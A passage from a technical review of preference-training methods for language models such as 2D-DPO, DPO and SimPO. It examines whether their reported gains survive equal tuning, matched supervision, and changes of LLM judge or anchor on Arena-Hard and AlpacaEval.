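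The same $\beta$ also has a different effect in DPO and 2D-DPO. Both losses push less on a pair as the policy's lead on it grows, but DPO uses the lead for the whole answer, while 2D-DPO uses the lead for each pair of sentences. If the policy has a lead of 2 spread evenly over five sentence pairs, DPO's push has fallen to $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, while 2D-DPO's is still $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.40$ for each pair. With identical settings, 2D-DPO therefore keeps learning from examples that DPO has largely stopped learning from. A different $\beta$ or a higher learning rate might have given DPO some of the same benefit.

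The 2D-DPO experiments used a low learning rate, $10^{-7}$. The lowest rate Gorbatovski and colleagues tried when tuning their methods was three times as high, and the lowest Chen, Liu and colleagues tried was ten times as high. The low rate may be why DPO improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct so much less in the 2D-DPO paper than in the AlphaDPO experiments.

### What remains after equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison of preference-training methods with equal tuning for eight methods, including DPO, SimPO and ORPO. They first trained the models on the same example answers, then applied each method to the same UltraFeedback pairs. For every method they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The starting models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the main tests were AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

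ORPO shows how much an unequal set-up can matter. In its original form, ORPO trains on example answers and preferences in a single stage. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, this version scored 14.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while DPO, which followed a separate stage of training on example answers, scored 23.4. When ORPO followed the same first stage, it scored 24.1. DPO's apparent 8.6-point advantage had come from the extra stage, not its loss. In the main experiment, tuning $\beta$ added a further 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT, a related method.

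After tuning, most differences between methods were small. On the 3B model, the intervals overlapped and no method led throughout. On the 8B model, one difference between groups of methods remained. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which train on the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, scored from 19.0 to 21.5 on Arena-Hard, while four methods that raise the chosen answer and lower the rejected one separately scored from 13.5 to 17.3. Of the 70 ways to divide these eight methods into two groups of four, this one has the largest difference, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The same two groups separated on Mistral 7B.

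All eight methods learn from one verdict per pair, so the study doesn't test multi-dimensional signals. It shows that equal tuning can remove a lead of several points but doesn't remove every difference. 2D-DPO, AMoPO and λ-DPO have not been compared this way, and their leads over well-chosen scalar baselines are mostly smaller than the effect of tuning on ORPO.

### The best of many settings

Choosing a setting by its benchmark score inflates that score, because the choice favors settings that scored well by chance. With 500 prompts, a win rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.5 between policies, the highest-scoring of five equally good settings would beat a single-setting baseline of the same quality by 1.7 points on average. The highest-scoring of 20 would beat it by 2.7 points. Both gaps are larger than 2D-DPO's leads over DPO on Arena-Hard with its two main starting models.

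2D-DPO's main results use the best of five $\beta$ values that Li, He and colleagues tried on the test benchmarks. They also chose the five aspect weights by a heuristic search. Umer and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores for 13 configurations of GPRL with the 8B reward model after three epochs, but for only one configuration of the scalar run. They used three subspaces and a drift threshold of 0.2, which were the best of the values they tried. Picking the best configuration can't produce a 14.59-point lead from prompt noise alone, but it could account for part of the lead, especially if scores also vary between training runs.

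Choosing settings and checkpoints on different data from the final test avoids this problem. For example, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose them by comparing its DPO runs on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and kept AlpacaEval for the final test.

Relying on a single starting model has a similar effect. Researchers who develop a method on one model keep the design choices that work there, while the baseline's usual settings come from work on other models. GPRL's comparison with scalar GRPO uses only Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reversals in OXRL and the unstable rankings that Mahadik and colleagues found suggest that GPRL's lead would be different on another model, though not necessarily smaller.

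### Small gains in the same direction

Small gains are stronger evidence when they all favor the same method. 2D-DPO beat 1D-DPO on three benchmarks with each of two starting models. If each of these six comparisons were an independent coin toss, 2D-DPO would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning them all.

The three benchmarks use different prompts, so luck with the prompts on one shouldn't carry over to the others. The six wins are therefore fair evidence that these particular 2D-DPO policies are slightly better than these particular 1D-DPO policies. They are much weaker evidence about the methods, because there are only two pairs of policies, and a policy from a training run that happened to turn out well would tend to score better on all three benchmarks. If the two methods were equally good, 2D-DPO would still produce the better policy in both pairs a quarter of the time.

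Mahadik and colleagues ranked DPO settings on four chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was between 0.47 and 0.84, depending on model size. If the luck of a training run is correlated across benchmarks to a similar degree, say 0.7, three benchmarks provide about as much information as $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.7) = 1.25$ independent ones. The comparisons also share their training labels and their judge, so an error in either could favour 2D-DPO in all of them.

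Agreement between papers is better evidence, since 2D-DPO, AMoPO and λ-DPO come from different teams and use different losses. But researchers seldom publish a new method that fails to beat its baselines, so the published results are skewed towards successes. Each team also has an incentive to tune its own method more carefully than the baseline. Having more papers reduces chance error but doesn't remove a bias that consistently favours the new method.

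## Could the gain come from more supervision rather than more dimensions?

The gain could come from more supervision in methods that learn from extra aspect scores. 2D-DPO can receive more than a hundred labels for a pair of answers, while DPO receives one. Experiments with a single dimension also show that more detailed labels alone can improve results. This objection doesn't apply to GPRL, because its reward model was trained on the same answer pairs, with one preference label per pair, as the scalar reward model it was compared with.

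### What "the same data" can mean

Papers often state that all the methods trained on the same data, which can mean four things:

| What the methods share | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Prompts | the answers, the labels and the annotator |
| Prompts and answers | the number of labels and the annotator |
| Number of labels | how long each label takes and how much information it contains |
| Labelling cost | how many answers the labels cover, and in how much detail |

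2D-DPO and DPO shared prompts and answers. Suppose that both answers in a pair have twelve sentences. GPT-4o scores every sentence on five aspects, so the pair has

$$2 \times 12 \times 5 = 120$$

scores, while DPO uses one binary label. 1D-DPO, the version with helpfulness scores only, has 24. Even the comparison between 1D-DPO and 2D-DPO therefore changes the number of labels along with the number of aspects.

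Counting labels exaggerates the difference in information. A binary label holds at most one bit and a score from 0 to 4 at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, so 120 scores could hold up to 279 bits. The actual total is much lower, because the aspects overlap and some scores hardly vary. For example, about 99% of sentences get the top safety score. If all the others get the same low score, the 24 safety scores together hold less than 2 bits on average.

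2D-DPO also adds up each sentence's five scores before the loss uses them. If the five scores largely measure the same quality, the sum is just a less noisy measurement of it. With 2D-DPO's aspect weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.6, so the sum would be as reliable as an average of 3.6 independent scores if GPT-4o's errors on the five aspects were independent and equally large. The reduction in noise alone could explain a half-point lead over 1D-DPO, and having GPT-4o score helpfulness several times might have produced the same benefit.

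### A stronger annotator

The extra scores may also come from a better annotator. People provided the original HelpSteer2 ratings, whereas GPT-4o scored the sentences for 2D-DPO. Song treats the type of annotator, the level of detail and the number of objectives as three separate choices, and 2D-DPO differs from DPO in all three. GPT-4o's scores can't change which answer counts as chosen, but they determine which sentences stay in the loss and how much weight each one gets.

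*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the source of a scalar signal can matter. The researchers treated a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge of quality. They trained one policy online on the judge's scores and another, with the same algorithm, on the scores of a second reward model that had learned from the judge's preferences. The judge then compared each policy with the starting model. At 8 billion parameters, the policy trained on the judge's own scores won 78.6% of comparisons and the other won 57.3%. At 70 billion, the figures were 85.7% and 52.9%.

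This is an extreme case, because the better annotator also graded the results. Still, the differences of 21 and 33 points arose without any change in the number of dimensions. A multi-dimensional method with labels from a strong model may likewise beat a scalar method with weaker labels because of label quality.

### Different labels for the same answers

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had the same annotators rate the answers and compare them directly, which allows a closer look at labels. The five-attribute reward model learned from five times as many ratings as the helpfulness-only model, yet scored 0.6 points lower on RewardBench. The team also gave the five-attribute model a tuning advantage by choosing its weights through a grid search of about four million combinations on RewardBench itself.

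Some of the extra ratings probably had little to do with what people prefer. The annotators also explained their preferences in writing. According to a language model's classification, 78% of these explanations discussed helpfulness and 61% correctness, but only 8% discussed complexity.

More information about a single dimension did help. The annotators marked each preference as slight, ordinary or strong, which gives a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model ignores the strength, and scored 91.5. The team then multiplied each pair's loss by its strength:

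$$\ell = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This raised the score to 92.7 without any new pairs or dimensions. The form of the loss also mattered, because subtracting $m$ from the reward difference inside $\sigma$ left the score at 91.5.

Other additions made the reward models worse, so the number of labels is a poor measure of how much useful supervision a method receives. A model trained to write out an annotator's explanation before naming the better answer scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 when it was trained only to name the better answer. The reward model trained on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7 using only the three most similar annotations for each pair and leaving out pairs on which even these differed widely. Including those pairs lowered the score to 92.7, and also using every annotation lowered it to 92.3.

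The team tested whether a second round of training alone could explain that model's lead by repeating the round with pairs derived from the old ratings. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than after the first round, so the lead depended on the new comparisons.

The choice of labels had a larger effect on policies. The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO on pairs derived from helpfulness ratings, on direct comparisons, and on direct comparisons with the strength-weighted loss:

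| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 | 8.22 |
| Pairs derived from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 | 8.61 |
| Direct comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |
| Direct comparisons with strength | 41.0 | 52.9 | 8.74 |

The model trained on direct comparisons scored 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval and 5.1 points higher on Arena-Hard than the model trained on derived pairs. Both learned from one verdict per pair, and the answers came from the same collection. The two sets of pairs weren't identical, because the team removed ties and disagreements from the direct comparisons, and the team trained each model only once. Even so, the AlpacaEval difference is more than three standard errors and far larger than 2D-DPO's lead over 1D-DPO.

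This result also casts doubt on scalar baselines. HelpSteer2 at first contained only ratings, so a scalar method trained on it has to use preference pairs derived from those ratings. The DPO baseline in the 2D-DPO paper was probably trained this way, and it might have been stronger if trained on direct comparisons.

### Equal cost and one dimension

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback at equal labelling cost. The model was T5-large, which is small by today's standards, and its task was to answer factual questions from given passages. For detailed feedback, annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. For scalar feedback, the same group of annotators saw four answers to each question and stated a preference within each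 of the six possible pairs. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes and cost \$1.65 per question.

The detailed labels covered one answer per question, while the preferences covered four. The researchers trained a reward model for each type of error and one on the overall preferences, then used them in reinforcement learning. On held-out pairs, the reward model for missing information picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. The overall model picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. The annotators also agreed more often about specific errors than about overall preferences.

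People then compared the final policies' answers to 200 questions. They preferred the policy trained with detailed feedback in 30.5% of cases and the scalar one in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. That is 61 wins to 49, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The detailed-feedback policy had a clearer lead on completeness, with 39 wins to 19.

Because the detailed feedback specified both the type and the location of an error, this experiment can't separate the value of more aspects from that of more precise locations. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues varied only how often the reward arrived. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using the score $T$ from an automatic toxicity detector. The scalar run received $1 - T(y)$ at the end of each answer $y$. The other run received a reward after every sentence, equal to the fall in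 toxicity since the previous one. For an answer of $n$ sentences, these rewards add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[T(y_{1:j-1}) - T(y_{1:j})\big] = T(y_{1:0}) - T(y)$$

where $y_{1:j}$ is the answer up to the end of sentence $j$, and $y_{1:0}$ is the empty answer. The first term on the right is a constant, so both runs rank whole answers in the same way. The sentence rewards merely show where the toxicity arose.

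Before training, the worst of four sampled answers had an average toxicity of 0.192. Training with one reward at the end of the answer lowered this to 0.130, and training with a reward for each sentence lowered it to 0.081. Sentence rewards also made the text more fluent, as measured by a larger language model. Toxicity was the only dimension in both runs, so the reduction became 1.8 times as large because the rewards located the problem. 1D-DPO may outperform DPO for a similar reason, since 1D-DPO, like the full 2D-DPO, scores individual sentences.

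### The choice of pairs

Methods that start from the same dataset may still train on different pairs. A scalar method usually drops ties, for example, while a method with a separate loss for each aspect can learn from two equally helpful answers that differ in correctness. Aspect scores can also help a developer discard bad pairs, which can improve a policy even if the scores never enter the loss.

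In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of preference pairs matters. They ran ordinary DPO with the same training settings on five public datasets and averaged scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction-following. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B, DPO raised the average from 50.1 to 50.4 with HelpSteer, 51.4 with UltraFeedback and 54.0 with TuluDPO, the best of the five. These differences partly reflect dataset size, since TuluDPO is much larger than HelpSteer.

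UltraMix, a selection from all five datasets, reached 56.0 despite being 30% smaller than TuluDPO, so size can't explain its result. To build it, Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to rate the prompts and a reward model to score both answers in each pair. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Used alone, removing the other pairs gave 51.7 and selecting by prompt quality gave 53.3, both below TuluDPO's score.

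Part of UltraMix's lead may come from tuning to the tests. The first version, which combined both kinds of filter, reached 54.2, barely above TuluDPO. After seeing where it scored poorly, the researchers added maths, coding and instruction-following examples to produce the final version. The study also didn't use AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, so its point differences don't translate directly to those benchmarks. But every run learned from one preference label per pair, and different selections from the same five datasets gave averages more than four points apart. The scores used to build UltraMix are also extra supervision, which a count of training labels would not include.

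Sun and colleagues point out that a model can learn a dataset's preferences without scoring higher on MT-Bench, which may reward other things. They trained their 8B model once on real users' prompts and once on synthetic prompts. The model's scores from Nemotron-4-340B-RM, which had labelled both datasets, rose steadily in both runs and were higher with the real prompts. MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show either pattern.

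A multi-dimensional method may therefore lead on AlpacaEval because its labels happen to be closer to what AlpacaEval rewards. It may also learn its aspects well yet gain nothing on the benchmark. Sun, Zhang and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by using one known judge for both labelling and testing. This is useful for comparing algorithms but doesn't show whether people would like the answers.

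They also used their set-up to test whether more answers per prompt help. With one of their offline losses, the 8B policy beat its starting model 69.1% of the time when it learned from two answers per prompt and 70.2% with four, a difference within the margin of error. But in the λ-DPO experiment, switching from pairs to lists of four answers brought most of the improvement. The value of extra labels seems to depend on the loss and the data, so researchers need to test it separately for each method.

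### Controls that would isolate the dimensions

Three controls would help to separate the number of dimensions from the amount and quality of supervision. Each is a comparison between the multi-dimensional method and another run:

| The other run | If the two score the same | If the multi-dimensional method scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar training on pairs ranked by the summed aspect scores | A scalar method can make equally good use of the aspect scores | The single verdict discards something useful |
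| Scalar training on repeated overall labels at equal cost | The amount of labelling explains the gain | Separate questions reveal something that repeated overall judgements miss |
| The same method with scores shuffled between aspects | The method doesn't benefit from knowing which aspect a score belongs to | The method benefits from knowing it |

MGDA-Decoupled beat a scalar baseline of the first kind. Such a win could come from the separate aspects or from the size of the gap between two answers, since a verdict discards both. A further scalar run could use the gap in summed scores as the strength $m$ in the weighted loss above. For a method like 2D-DPO, the scalar run should also have one overall score per sentence, or the test will mix the effect of scoring separate aspects with the effect of scoring each sentence.

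The second control needs to use the same annotator and budget for the scalar and multi-dimensional runs. Li, He and colleagues used five GPT-4o prompts for each pair, one per aspect, so the scalar run could use the average of overall sentence scores from five prompts. The rubric experiments in ARES need a similar control, since a judge that marks several criteria makes more judgements than one that gives a single score.

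Repeated labels from one model have a weakness, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If each label's error has variance $\tau^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the average of $n$ labels has an error variance of

$$\tau^2\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\Big)$$

With $c = 0.5$, five labels reduce the variance by only 40%, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than half. A fair test should therefore also include scalar baselines with the same budget spent in other ways, such as on new prompts or a second annotator.

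For the third control, a researcher would randomly reassign the five scores to the five aspects, using the same reassignment for both answers in a pair. In the example from the first section, A's clarity score of 1 and B's of 4 might both move to correctness. The number of labels and the unweighted totals would stay the same, but the scores would no longer show which quality was at fault. Rescaling each aspect's scores first would keep differences in their usual level or spread from affecting the result.

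Shuffling scores among aspects can't affect a method that adds them up with equal weights. If the weights are unequal, as in 2D-DPO, shuffling would sometimes apply the large weight for correctness to the safety score, which is nearly constant, and that alone might make the policy worse. A simpler control for these methods would be to use equal weights without shuffling. Shuffling is better suited to methods with a separate loss for each aspect.

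The effect of shuffling also depends on the dataset. UltraFeedback's aspects are so highly correlated that shuffling them might change little, even for a method that could use conflicts between them. Wu and colleagues' question-answering task would be a more sensitive test because its rewards conflict. Removing the relevance reward made answers 76% longer and sharply raised the completeness score.

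The papers on 2D-DPO, AMoPO and λ-DPO report none of these three controls.

### Denser labels as a practical benefit

A defender of multi-dimensional signals can reply that denser labels are the practical benefit of having several dimensions. Someone who has already read an answer can give more information by rating its correctness, clarity and completeness than by giving three overall verdicts, which would mostly be the same. Song makes a related argument for labelling individual steps or sentences, which gives the policy a signal about where an error lies. A developer whose policy improves may not care whether the dimensions or the extra information caused the improvement.

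This is a good argument for collecting aspect labels, and Wu and colleagues' reward-model results support it, but it doesn't justify keeping the labels separate during training. If ordinary DPO on summed scores works equally well, the developer can benefit from the labels without a more complicated loss.

The argument is also weaker when the annotator is a language model. A person can read an answer once and then judge several qualities, but 2D-DPO used five GPT-4o prompts, each containing both full answers and an instruction to evaluate every sentence in writing. The cost of labelling therefore rose almost in proportion to the number of aspects.

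## Would another judge give the same ranking?

Another judge will usually agree on the order of models whose scores are far apart, but it can change the order of close ones. In one comparison on Arena-Hard, replacing the judge turned a new method's 3.7-point lead over SimPO into a 1.4-point deficit. When GPT-4.1 judged the same answers again under the same instructions, the total still moved by about a point, roughly twice 2D-DPO's lead over its one-aspect version.

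### A retired judge

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, wanted to test a new variant of DPO on Arena-Hard. They found that they couldn't reproduce earlier results, because those came from a version of GPT-4 Turbo that, they report, OpenAI has since retired. They therefore took the models that the SimPO team had released, all trained from the same version of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4.1 judge them. The first column below gives the scores from the 2024 SimPO paper:

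| | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 | v2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |

SimPO and DPO scored far above the starting model in 2024, but in the regrading all eight preference-trained models scored below it. Most of the change comes from the starting model's score, which rose by 23.1 points, while DPO's hardly moved and SimPO's fell by 3.3.

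The two regradings used different prompts and anchors, but 34 of the 36 pairs among the nine models have the same order in both. On v2.0, one of the other two pairs is tied, and DPO and SimPO swap places with overlapping intervals. Because the regradings agree so closely, the reversal probably comes from something they share, such as the judge, the way the models produced their answers, the scoring, or the models themselves.

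GPT-4.1 may rate the starting model's answers higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. In that case, the gains of 2024 depended heavily on the old judge. But a newer judge doesn't always reverse such gains. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini as judges on Arena-Hard v0.1, and both rated DPO and SimPO well above the starting model. The starting model in that paper was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had extensive preference training, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

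The answers could also differ from those of 2024. A wrong prompt format or a different length limit can hurt some models more than others, and Qu and colleagues list no generation settings for the regrading. They also don't say whether they applied style control, an adjustment that would help a model that writes short, plain answers. Their own starting model, trained by the same recipe, probably writes such answers, since length control raises its AlpacaEval score from 3.7 to 6.8. Still, style control would need an unusually large effect to explain a rise of 23 points.

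The score of 26.4 is suspiciously high, so the model may also have been mislabelled. GPT-4.1-mini gave the much more thoroughly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only 23.6, and GPRL, which started from that model, scored 1.3 on v2.0. However, CPO came second in both regradings. Its loss includes a term for imitating the chosen answers, which should keep it closer to the starting model, so its high score fits a real preference for that style of answer. Having GPT-4.1 judge the original 2024 answers would show whether the judge alone was responsible.

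Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, has been retired, which also affects AlpacaEval 2.0 because it uses the same judge by default. The published 2D-DPO scores came from GPT-4 Turbo too, so researchers who want to compare a new method with them would have to regrade the old methods with a current judge.

### Two judges for the same models

Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rankings of five answers per prompt instead of a single pair. A reward model ranked the answers by one overall score, so the signal was scalar, but it contained more information than one verdict. Their best-performing loss uses only the order of the answers. They applied it to the top and bottom answers alone, to the best answer against the other four, and to the best two answers in order. The table shows their Arena-Hard v0.1 scores under two judges:

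| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 20.9 | −2.7 |
| DPO | 32.6 | 25.9 | −6.7 |
| SimPO | 33.5 | 27.2 | −6.3 |
| New loss, one pair | 36.5 | 27.4 | −9.1 |
| New loss, best of five | 36.3 | 25.4 | −10.9 |
| New loss, best two of five | 37.2 | 25.8 | −11.4 |

A judge that lowers every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. What matters is the lead of one policy over another under judge $J$,

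$$\text{lead}_J(A,B) = \text{score}_J(A) - \text{score}_J(B)$$

and a new judge changes this lead if it lowers one score more than the other. GPT-5-mini lowered SimPO by 6.3 points and the best-two version by 11.4, so a lead of 3.7 became a deficit of 1.4. The 95% intervals overlap under both judges, so neither order is certain.

The judges also give opposite results on whether the extra information helps. Training on the best two answers scores 0.7 points higher than training on one pair when GPT-4.1-mini is the judge, but 1.6 points lower when GPT-5-mini is. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are as large as many of the leads papers report for multi-dimensional methods.

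Large leads can also shrink when the judge changes. The best-two version beats its starting model by 13.6 points with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, but by 4.9 with GPT-5-mini. GPRL's 14.59-point lead comes from a different benchmark and might hold up better, but its size alone doesn't guarantee that most of it would remain under another judge.

With Gemma-2-9B-it, both judges gave the same ranking. GPT-4.1-mini gave the starting model 43.3, SimPO 57.4, DPO 59.9 and the best-two version 60.9. GPT-5-mini gave them 38.2, 47.0, 49.4 and 51.0, respectively.

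### The same answers, judged again

Yorke isolated the judge's contribution in October 2026 by keeping every answer fixed. The answers came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and the anchor o3-mini, on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. GPT-4.1 judged them under eight sets of instructions, which combined three choices:

- Arena-Hard's usual criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- reasoning before the verdict, or only the verdict
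- no description of the task, or a description of it as coding assistance

Yorke ran the usual instructions three times and each of the other seven sets twice, all on one day. The judge was a pinned version of GPT-4.1, meaning a dated version that the provider doesn't update. Its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was zero.

Each verdict became a number from −2 (much worse than the anchor) to 2 (much better). Yorke averaged the two answer orders to get a score $s_i$ for prompt $i$, counted a positive score as a win, zero as a tie and a negative score as a loss, and computed the total as

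$$\text{total} = 50 + 25\,\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the $s_i$. This differs from Arena-Hard's own scoring, which gives strong preferences extra weight, but the conclusions are the same under both.

With the usual instructions, the three totals were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between any two of these runs, about 21.2% of prompts changed their outcome. A change of instructions should therefore be compared with this background rate. Yorke subtracted the average rerun rate of the two sets of instructions being compared:

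$$\text{excess} = F(\text{new}, \text{usual}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(\text{new}, \text{new}) + F(\text{usual}, \text{usual})\big)$$

$F$ is the share of prompts whose outcome differs between two runs. Switching from the usual instructions to the accuracy-first criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes. Reruns changed 19.3% and 21.2%, so the switch changed 6.7 points more than the reruns did on average.

| Change to the instructions | Change in total | Outcomes that differ | Excess |
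|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 7.9 |
| Verdict only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Verdict only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 35.0 |
| All three | −3.71 | 44.3% | 32.0 |

Asking the judge for only a verdict, without an explanation, had by far the largest effect. It raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, but only 4.0% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. The verdict-only instructions also left out the steps of writing a reference answer and correcting errors, so the missing explanation may not be the main cause.

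In May 2026, Yorke also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges, running each once under the usual instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than a rerun of GPT-4.1 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the total by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes. Outcomes reversed outright on 7.9% of prompts with Gemini and 8.5% with Claude, compared with 2.0% when GPT-4.1 judged again in October. The judges ran with different software and output settings, which may account for some of the disagreement.

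One programming prompt shows how much can depend on the judge. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples in the prompt, and o3-mini's passed them all. In May, GPT-4.1 under the usual instructions still declared the failing program a decisive winner. The working program won when Gemini or Claude was the judge, when the accuracy-first instructions were used, and when Yorke repeated the GPT-4.1 test in August.

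### Stable totals and unstable verdicts

The total can stay nearly the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Between the first two October runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If each of those scores had changed by one point on the scale from −2 to 2, the net change would have been seven points over 497 prompts, or 0.35 points in the total. If all 105 had changed by one point in the same direction, the total would have changed by 5.3 points. It actually changed by 1.2 points, because some scores changed by more than one point and others changed without altering the outcome.

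When a judge is rerun, verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in the total, and they cancel more completely as the number of prompts grows. If the changes are independent and equally likely to favor either model, their number grows in proportion to the number of prompts, but the typical net change grows only with the square root of the number of prompts. A benchmark's overall score can therefore stay nearly the same on a rerun even if many individual verdicts change.

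Most of the unstable prompts were close to a tie. Yorke used a third run to score how far each prompt was from a tie. A rerun changed the result for 43.4% of the prompts that scored exactly zero, but for only about 5% of those that scored at least 1.5 in either direction.

Yorke's 21.2% is probably higher than usual, because the two models were chosen for being nearly equal in strength. In a study that Yorke cites, Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. An 8-billion-parameter policy that usually loses to o3-mini should also have fewer close comparisons.

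Changed verdicts don't cancel out when a new judge consistently leans one way. Claude's verdicts moved the total by about four points because more of the changes went in one direction. Gemini's changes happened to balance for this pair of models, but they might not for another pair. A matching total for one model is therefore weak evidence that two judges would rank a whole set of models alike.

### Why close rivals change places

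A one-point change can alter a model's rank only when other models have similar scores. When Yorke combined each of the three unchanged October runs with Arena-Hard's published verdicts on 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th. Several models were within about two points of it.

The same variation affects comparisons between training methods. The three totals have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If a judge grades two policies separately, with this much variation in each total, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $0.6\sqrt{2} \approx 0.85$. The judge's own variation could therefore plausibly explain a lead of up to about 1.7 points, or two standard deviations. 2D-DPO's leads over DPO on Arena-Hard with its two main starting models are smaller than that, and so is AMoPO's lead over SimPO at 7B. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard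 deviation, and the judges in those papers may have been more or less consistent than GPT-4.1.

The standard error of a win rate already includes random variation in the judge's verdicts, because inconsistent verdicts add to the spread between prompts. But this variation limits the benefit of testing both policies on the same prompts, because the judge's random errors on one policy's answers are independent of its errors on the other's.

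Individual verdicts matter more when researchers use them as training labels. When a model labels one pair at a time, errors can't cancel out before they enter the dataset. Repeated labels can reduce this noise, but Yorke's results suggest that they would do less about disagreements between judges. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.76 between runs of GPT-4.1, but was 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude and 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

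### The choice of anchor

The choice of anchor, the model that every other model is compared with, also affects the ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with more than 850,000 comparisons. Five judges compared every pair among 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, which gave a full ranking for each judge. The researchers then ranked the models using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

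Anchors in the middle of the ranking worked best. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B as the anchor reproduced the order of about 98% of model pairs in the full ranking, while OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, reproduced 91%. The gap was larger when measured against Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Qwen3 32B, the best anchor by this measure, matched the human order for 79% of pairs, and o3 matched it for 66%.

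Using a very strong anchor wastes comparisons. In roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't show which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share of any anchor.

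They then calculated how many prompts a test needs. Suppose one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts. A one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting this lead needs 617 informative prompts. With $I$ as the informative share, the total is

$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{617}{I}$$

which comes to 1,012 prompts with o3-mini and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. A test that also uses the strength of the preferences needs fewer, about 930 with an average anchor, but that is still more than the benchmark has.

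The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. When the judges compared all pairs, Kendall's tau between their rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a spread of 0.181. For any one judge, tau differed by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst anchors.

AlpacaEval showed the same pattern. Among 11 models, the ranking from the weakest anchor, Falcon 40B, had a tau of 0.60 with the full ranking, while those from Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B reached 0.96. The two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family of AlpacaEval's own anchor, gave 0.78 and 0.89.

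Whether an anchor is middling depends on the models in the test. o3-mini suits the 22 models in this study but is far too strong for small policies like GPRL's, which almost never beat it. When a new method has a natural competitor, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the two directly. For a multi-dimensional method, that would be a scalar policy trained from the same starting model. With three policies, comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside anchor.

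Direct comparisons still need to show the answers in both orders, because always showing one method's answer in the same position, as may have happened with AMoPO, can inflate that method's win rate.

### Pinned versions, repeated runs and panels

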